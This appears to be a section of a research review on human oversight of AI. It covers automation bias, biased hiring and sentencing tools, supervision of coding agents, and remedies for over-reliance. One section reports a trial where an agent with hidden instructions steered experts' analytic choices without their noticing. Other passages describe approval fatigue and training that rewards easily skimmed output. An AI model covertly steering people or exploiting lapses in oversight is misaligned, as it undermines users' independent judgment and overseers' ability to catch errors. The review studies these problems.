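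Judges also used this discretion in a less defensible way, as they were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps in the state as a whole, but gaps did widen in the courts where it seemed to influence judges most.

Judges' own interests may also have influenced their sentencing. Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenders that could only justify longer sentences, yet sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average after it was introduced. In interviews, many judges said that it was worse for them to release someone who reoffended than to imprison someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame for being lenient. They did not test this explanation, but it resembles how agreeing with an AI can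 be safer for a doctor who might be sued.

### Overseeing a discriminatory system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to repay. They then trained AI models to use facts such as education, income and an interview score to predict who would do well.

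Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and decided whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third worked without AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

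Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and the recommendations changed whom they chose. Those working alone favoured women over men with similar applications. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. But the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The AI had this effect even though participants often ignored it. When it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. But the generic AI always favored men, so its weak influence on each choice added up to a clear bias over thousands of choices. A supervisor reviewing any single decision would have had little reason to suspect the AI.

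Gaudeul and colleagues describe this low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. The models that used gender and nationality were right about 92% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, although the researchers did not check either figure on new data. A participant who noticed the generic AI's bias therefore still had a financial reason to follow it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants said that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some participants who seemed to miss the discrimination may have noticed it and chosen to accept it.

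EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment clearly supports the first point. It also shows that overseers' own biases affect their decisions, since participants who preferred a certain kind of applicant tended to choose that kind. But these preferences had as much influence when participants worked without the AI, so the AI did not make them act on their biases more.

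The experiment also shows why a court might struggle to decide whether an overseer had failed. The generic AI's recommendation of a man could be right if the employer values predicted performance above all, but wrong if the employer values equal treatment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, raises this problem for Article 14. Suppliers have to document how accurate their system should be, including for particular groups, so overseers can compare its results with those figures. But it is unclear whether an overseer must also accept the supplier's idea of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that automation bias led to a wrong one. According to the analysis, expert testimony seems for now to be the only workable way to prove the bias in court.

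### Correcting a mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers in which there was much less doubt about the right answer. Each teacher saw a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw work with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

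The main result is that the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger for harsh marks that seemed to come from an AI. The gap is the number of points, on a ten-point scale, between the teacher's own mark and the fair mark, so if the fair mark is 8 and the teacher gives 6, the gap is 2. The 22% refers to the size of this gap, not to the share of errors that teachers missed or the share of teachers who missed them.

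| Average gap, in points out of 10 | Suggestion from a colleague | Suggestion from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

For harsh marks, the two averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, the difference grew to 0.30 points, or 22% of 1.39. The AI label therefore lowered the student's mark by about a third of a point out of ten.

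The label mattered less than the suggested mark itself. A teacher who left a harsh 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3. The average gap was about half that even when the mark came from a colleague, so teachers corrected only around half of an error they could have worked out from the list in front of them. With lenient marks, they left nearly two-thirds of the error uncorrected. However, the study had no group without a suggested mark, so some of the gap may reflect teachers' own views of what the work was worth. For example, a teacher might be reluctant to give any student 2 out of 10, whatever the suggestion.

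For lenient marks, the difference between the two labels was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the AI label affected harsh marks differently from lenient ones.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh marks mainly to the AI's perceived competence. They reason that teachers who think a strict grader is competent may leave its marks alone. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying those choices.

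The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a higher degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these teachers and others were uncertain, but they do not support the idea that an organisation can find good overseers by picking the staff most comfortable with AI.

The list made the task easier than ordinary marking, where teachers have to work out for themselves whether an answer is right. But each teacher marked only one exercise in an online survey, and the reward for taking part was a 50-cent donation to charity. They might take more care over a mark that affected one of their own students.

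### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm even when officials follow them. He surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concludes that they assume people can do this effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. Having a reviewer reassures the public and the agency, so the agency may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. If the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the output.

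The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer in the F-18 case did something similar, although the Army itself had taught crews to trust the system. Article 14 partly guards against this by making the supplier responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, but it does not require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors.

The evidence better supports the claim that a reviewer may not catch a particular kind of error than the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. The Greek teachers reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, and Virginia's judges often overruled the tool. The judges used their discretion to spare young people from prison, but not to treat black and white defendants with the same score alike.

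Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval through a democratic process. Green calls this institutional oversight because it makes the agency answerable for the whole arrangement, including the work it gives to individual reviewers.

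An agency could produce such evidence by having its staff review cases with known answers. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 40 of 1,000 applicants. Reviewers overturn 20 of those refusals, but they also approve 30 people whom the system had rightly turned down. Total mistakes rise from 40 to 50. The review may still be worthwhile, since a wrongful refusal could make a family lose its home, while a wrongful payment might cost the state a few hundred euros. The agency would have to publish both figures and defend its decision to keep the review, which it need not do under a rule that only requires a reviewer.

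The proposal could also delay improvements. Officials who decide without an algorithm rarely have to prove that they decide well. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the effect of a risk score depends on what it replaces, and Virginia's judges sentenced black and white defendants differently before they had the tool. If an agency has to justify a new system but not its existing practice, it may keep the existing practice even when the new system is better. A fair test would compare the system alone, officials alone, and the two together.

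### Appeals, accountability and context

Human review may be worth having even if it catches few of a system's errors. It gives people someone to appeal to and someone who must answer for the decision, and a reviewer can consider circumstances that the system has no information about.

In their comments at the end of the survey, the Greek teachers described pupils in such circumstances, including some who had been ill, had learning difficulties or came from abusive homes. One teacher asked how to grade a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. Three-quarters of the comments that expressed reservations about AI grading raised moral concerns of this kind and a quarter concerned technical limits, so a more accurate grading system would not resolve most of the objections.

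Overseers can also use context to excuse favouritism. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment likewise believed they were better than an AI at weighing an individual case, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that overseers favoured applicants like themselves. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. If overseers had to record the fact that made them overrule the system, someone could later check whether they treated that fact the same way for every applicant. Virginia's judges had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the guidelines, so they could, without giving written reasons, imprison someone whom the tool had recommended for an alternative.

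Appeals avoid one of the main difficulties of routine checking, which is that a reviewer who approves hundreds of cases a week has to find a few errors without knowing where they are. In an appeal, the person affected points to the supposed error and may bring evidence that neither the system nor the first reviewer had seen. For example, a benefits claimant can say that the income on file belongs to someone else with the same name, and an official can check that in minutes.

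Appeals help only people who know that a system was involved, understand enough about the decision to challenge it and have the time to do so. The SCHUFA case began because a woman could not find out how the agency had calculated her score. A biased hiring system is even harder to challenge, because a rejected applicant sees only their own result. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, researchers found the bias against women by comparing many choices. An employer or regulator with access to all the decisions could make the same comparison.

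Green's objection also applies to accountability. An official can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to make a different one. Such oversight takes staff time. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) describes a trial in which British universities and colleges tested AI tools for marking. The initial results suggest that keeping academics in charge of the marks is "more complex than one might initially think" and may not save them any time in the long run. If so, an institution that bought such a tool to save staff time could do so only by reducing oversight.

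## What happens when people supervise AI agents?

An AI agent can take actions such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. It may make dozens of choices before anyone sees a result. Its supervisor therefore has to decide which choices to check, unlike a teacher correcting a suggested mark, who has only one judgment to check.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session the user wrote about four prompts, and each prompt led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading all of that output at 240 words a minute would take about 40 minutes per session, not counting time to check whether it was right. Expert users, who are best able to check the work, received about five times as much text per prompt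 as novices.

Users also made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, leaving the rest to the agent. Many of the decisions left to the agent hardly matter to the user, but some determine what the result means. For example, if a manager asks for customers' average spending, the agent might leave out everyone with an incomplete record. The manager would receive a correctly calculated average and may never learn that the agent chose which customers to include.

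Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a session of 40 actions has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error. A user who must approve each action will, on average, see 99 correct requests for every wrong one, and people tend to miss errors that rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving requests stop paying close attention to them. Later actions also build on earlier ones, so a request can look reasonable because it follows from a mistake the user has already approved.

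### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, hard cases it cannot handle. But people practise for the hard cases by doing routine work. As a system does more, its operators lose skill and know less about what it is doing at any moment, so they are less prepared when they have to take over.

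A programmer who writes code every day learns which parts of it break easily. After a year of approving an agent's code, the same programmer may have to find a fault that the agent couldn't fix, in code that no one on their team wrote. The fall in polyp detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres fits Bainbridge's argument, though it may have had other causes.

Anthropic's data support one part of the argument, that expertise matters most when something goes wrong. Across all sessions, experts reached verified success, such as code that passed its tests, more than twice as often as novices. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts succeeded 15% of the time and novices 4%. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users whose sessions went well may have looked more expert. The data also compare different people, so they cannot show whether using an agent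 makes anyone less expert.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users do this and how often they interrupt the agent during a turn, which is the work it does between a user's message and its next stop.

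| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The first row covers only sessions in which users had told the agent not to ask, so it does not show how often users say yes when the agent asks.

The rise in automatic approval could come from complacency, like that of people using the steady automation in the 1993 flight experiment. Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

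Approving a coding agent's actions automatically can be a sensible use of limited attention. A user with 20 minutes to supervise 40 actions can give each request 30 seconds. With automatic approval, the user could instead spend those 20 minutes testing the finished code, where mistakes may be easier to see. This works because software can usually be tested and corrected before anyone depends on it.

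Full automatic approval does not work for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer, because a careful user would want to approve them in advance. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 40 actions per session would do something irreversible about once every three sessions.

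Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But a user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise while total corrections stay the same or fall. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have supervised the agent differently from the start.

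A small interview study somewhat supports the less favourable explanation. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, describes Google DeepMind's interviews with 12 people who use agents. Ten said they watched the agent to catch errors, but 11 turned to other things while it ran, seven of them to their phones or social media. Someone who does this can still check the finished result, but cannot be relied on to stop a bad action in time.

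People also seem to be less involved in more complex work. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

People can intervene less without the work getting worse. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the agent was improving during those months, so staff may have had fewer errors to catch. To tell complacency from good monitoring, researchers would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes users catch, and neither approvals nor interruptions measure that.

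### An agent with a hidden preference

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic of how far an agent influences choices that have no single right answer. Fifty people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative. Working with Claude Code, each participant estimated how much an advisory service had raised farms' productivity, then recommended whether to offer the service to every farm or end it.

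*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that the analysis required, each between two defensible options. Participants could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the groups' productivity after adjusting for differences between farms, or compare how much it had changed in each group. They could assess the effect on all member farms or only on those that had enrolled, and they could weight every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

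For each of these choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour, without the participant's knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

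On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent preferred it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). This estimate is also less precise because each participant made only one recommendation but four analytical choices.

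However, the agent may have influenced the recommendation earlier in the work. In an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences on the four analytical choices were alone enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board would expand the service only if productivity rose by about 3–4%. The choice of measure and method could put the estimate above or below that figure, and the recommendation would then follow without further persuasion. A supervisor who carefully questions an agent's conclusion may therefore be too late if the agent has already influenced the choices behind it.

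Participants had no wrong option to accept, so these results don't show over-reliance as earlier experiments measured it. The 86% is a measure of the agent's influence rather than an error rate. Following the agent may even have been reasonable, since someone who thinks two methods are equally good loses little by using the one a colleague suggests.

Problems would arise when many people take the same suggestion. Suppose 100 teams would split evenly between two methods if they worked alone. If they all used an agent that favoured the first method, and followed its suggestion as often as these participants did, 86 would choose that method. Someone reading their reports could mistake this for strong agreement among independent experts, when most of the agreement came from one model. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such false consensus, according to IT之家.

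Avoiding agents could also make work slower and more prone to error. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. It also reports a median time of 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work with or without the agent, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these gaps.

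Participants' own accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. They remembered most of their choices correctly, and over half felt that the recommendation was due more to them than to the agent. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The agent may have persuaded them to adopt its arguments as their own, or they may simply have gone along with it. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which.

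This is a problem for laws that depend on meaningful human involvement. A court or auditor reading these justifications would see a qualified person giving relevant reasons for a defensible choice. They could not tell from those reasons that the person would probably have chosen the other option, and defended it just as well, if the coin had landed the other way.

The trial has some weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out moderate differences. The agent also had instructions to take a side, so an ordinary agent may argue less for its preferences. But ordinary agents may share a preference across thousands of users, while coin flips divided the trial's agents about evenly.

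### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents. They blame the way companies now design and use the agents.

They argue that users take shortcuts because they have to pursue their own goal, follow a long plan and judge the safety of each step, all at once. Developers in one study they cite treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They add that as users do less of the underlying work, they lose the knowledge they need to notice when such a shortcut fails.

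Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. A tired supervisor tends to approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed output, which makes careful checking even less likely.

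They want companies to treat supervisors' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Developers should make agents ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgment, group related actions so people can assess them together, and leave routine checks to software. At important moments, the agent should make users think, for instance by asking what evidence would change their minds. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding supervisors for the volume of work they approve. The reviewer should not be someone who benefits when the output is approved.

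These proposals partly agree with Anthropic's view. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer and better-chosen approvals. The two disagree mainly about monitoring between approvals. Anthropic thinks experienced users can monitor an agent well, while Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people who mostly watch can stay alert and informed enough to step in.

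There is good evidence that supervising an agent is hard and that people often accept what automated systems give them, but weaker evidence that supervising agents makes the same people worse at it over time. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research about other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own difficulties, and early studies of chatbot users, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this work compares how many errors people catch in their first week of supervising agents with how many they catch after a year. The feedback loop is also a prediction, though a plausible one given the finding that Claude users gave higher ratings to potentially harmful conversations.

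Mitchell and colleagues propose a test that could provide the missing evidence, in which an employer plants known errors in an agent's work and records how many the supervisor finds. Suppose a supervisor objects to 5% of an agent's actions in January and 2% in June. The agent may have improved, or the supervisor may have stopped looking. If the supervisor also caught eight of ten planted errors in January but only four of ten equally difficult ones in June, a better agent cannot explain why the supervisor caught fewer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of supervising well.

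They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that the two differ because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works.

Results can improve even when supervision gets worse. If an agent makes ten errors and its supervisor catches eight, two get through. If a later version makes only two errors and a less attentive supervisor catches 40% of them, an average of 1.2 get through. That is fewer than before, though a supervisor who still caught 80% would have let through only 0.4. But if the later version's remaining errors are the unusual and serious ones, as Bainbridge's argument suggests, the outcome could be worse even though fewer errors get through.

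### When a model is the reviewer

Because agents produce more than people can read, a developer might use another language model to review the work. Models can read all of it without tiring, but like people, they can give too much or too little weight to output from tools and other algorithms.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They asked each model to rate its trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100 across 27 tasks. Every model's average rating was higher for human experts, by between 5 and 31 points. They then adapted Dietvorst and colleagues' betting experiment. Each model saw ten predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had to bet on one of them. One was right 90% of the time and the other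 50%.

The human was the better forecaster in half the trials, so a good judge would have bet on the algorithm half the time. The models bet on it about 70% of the time for forecasts of reoffending or students' performance. They favoured it less for heart disease (53% against 35% for the human, with no choice made in the rest). The bets thus contradicted the ratings, which is another reason not to judge reliance by a questionnaire. The models dated from 2024, and the larger ones were less likely to bet on the algorithm when it was worse, so current models may do better.

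In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in short pieces of code, a task closer to supervising a coding agent. The models were also given notes from an automated analysis tool. Some notes were true. Others were false claims that the code contained a necessary safety check or that one was missing. The models could test each claim against the code.

False assurances reduced the models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. When warned that a check was missing, the models looked for it and often found it, but they tended to accept assurances without looking. Radiologists in the Nottingham study similarly missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

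Telling the models to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and then showing the model which claims had proved false worked better. This raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for one model when the assurances were false, and did not reduce it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

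## Which remedies reduce over-reliance without causing distrust?

Checking each note against the code helped language models more than a general warning did, and the same may be true of people. A warning can reduce over-reliance just by making people less willing to accept any output, which increases under-reliance because they also reject more correct output. To reduce both errors, a remedy has to help people tell correct output from incorrect output.

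### Explanations

A popular idea is that people will notice an AI's bad reasoning if it explains its answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. All participants with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases that supported the answer.

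On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not measurably improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on two of the three tasks, less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if explanations made people readier to accept the AI's answers.

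Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations do reduce over-reliance. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could see the mistake.

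The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in smaller ones, which people could solve more easily themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help even in the large mazes, probably because matching them to the picture took effort. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion.

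Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly measured over-reliance, but people who saw the drawn route also solved more of the large mazes overall, so they had not just become more suspicious of the AI. The route helped because it exposed the error as a line through a wall, and checking it took less effort than solving the maze. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may not contain such an obvious sign of the error.

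### Sources and signs of doubt

Later experiments tested explanations and other remedies on answers from language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw a model's answer with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table's last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from the two averages.

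| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.3 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 0.1 |

The first two values are negative because participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers looked plausible.

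Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. However, people with sources still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

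The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant material could have the opposite effect by making a false answer look better supported.

Participants accepted 70% of the model's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent. As in the mazes, an explanation was more useful when it contained visible evidence of the error.

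*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three other remedies with about 400 people, who answered law-school admission questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The first was a disclaimer with a request to verify the advice. The second highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third gave only the argument for an answer, so people had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

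| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

Highlighting mostly made people more cautious overall, since they followed less of both the correct and the incorrect advice. The disclaimer seemed to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, and it was the only remedy that significantly improved the balance between right and wrong reliance (p = 0.04). But the researchers made 12 such comparisons across two tasks, so one result at this level could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer did not clearly help in the second task, estimating quantities such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. No remedy measurably changed people's final accuracy on either task.

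A fixed disclaimer may also stop working. People tend to ignore a warning that appears on every answer, and in the flight task, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no clear difference.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means making a person think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three versions of it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants either had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. The AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

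When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, these figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time.

Yet accuracy across all meals hardly changed, at 56% without forcing and 57% with it. These figures imply that on the meals where the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. This loss was smaller than the gain on the other meals, but it applied to three times as many meals. If the effects were the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lose nearly five correct answers per 100 and gain only one. Forcing could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

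Participants also rated the system as slightly more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64). They trusted it slightly less with forcing and were slightly less keen to use it often, but those differences could be due to chance.

Later results conflict with the finding that forcing reduces over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a paper on language models' roles in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse. In the heart-sound trial, deciding first did not improve overall accuracy.

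These studies used different tasks. Forcing gives people time to think but no new evidence. Someone who can identify the bread on a plate may use that time to find the AI's mistake, but someone who can't judge a patient's risk of violence may have no better answer after 30 seconds than before.

### Telling people when the AI is reliable

Developers often publish one accuracy figure for a system, but it doesn't show how reliable the system is on a particular case. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared such a figure with more specific information. They asked 272 people to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year from facts such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases. Participants learned after each case whether their answer was right.

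| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and "correct 80% of the time" | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above 80%, the score from always following the AI.

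Participants who read that the AI was 80% accurate had about a third higher odds of following its advice than those who saw only the prediction, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, though the increase for wrong advice could be due to chance. The accuracy figure seems to have made people more willing to accept the advice, whether or not it was right. Case-by-case information roughly doubled the odds of following right advice and did not clearly change the odds of following wrong advice overall, so it helped people tell the two apart.

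The benefit depended on whether the information suggested that the AI was less reliable than usual, which Behzad and colleagues had arranged for only four of the AI's eight errors. In those four cases, the odds that people followed the wrong advice fell by 39% when they were shown the AI's confidence and by 45% when they were shown its accuracy on similar people. In the other four, the information was misleadingly reassuring, and the odds rose to 2.8 times (confidence) and 1.9 times (accuracy) those of people who saw only the prediction.

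*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by a team that includes the same researchers, uses this experiment to make recommendations for doctors. It says that information about similar past cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the original results do not support this. In those cases, the information made people more likely to follow the wrong advice than if they had seen only the prediction. Confidence scores caused a larger increase, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. The participants were also members of the public who judged incomes and got immediate feedback, which doctors rarely get.

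The experiment supports giving people information about each case, and *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) had already found that showing an AI's uncertainty in each case made people more accurate. A hospital would first have to check that the AI makes more errors among its own patients when its confidence is low.

### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

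An AI can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong, so that people have fewer wrong answers to accept. But doing so might affect how they treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. For some participants, the AI always gave advice. The others read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and for two of the middle decisions they saw the message "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

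The 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly accepted 38% of this advice when the AI had always answered and 53% when it had sometimes declined to answer. The rest accepted 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the AI's refusals, so the effect depended on how skilled they believed they were.

Sometimes withholding the AI's advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. On questions they had first got wrong, those who always received advice accepted 57% of it early in the experiment and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes declined to advise, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. This second group also reported less mental effort, although statistically that accounted for only about two percentage points of the rise in acceptance.

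The experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance among confident people, but not how it affects over-reliance, because the AI's advice was never wrong. People who accept more correct advice after the AI abstains might accept more wrong advice too. They could even take abstention as proof that the AI gives advice only when it is right. The researchers also chose at random which decisions the AI would abstain from, whereas a real system would abstain on the hardest cases, where less confident users most want help.

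### Training, planted errors and incentives

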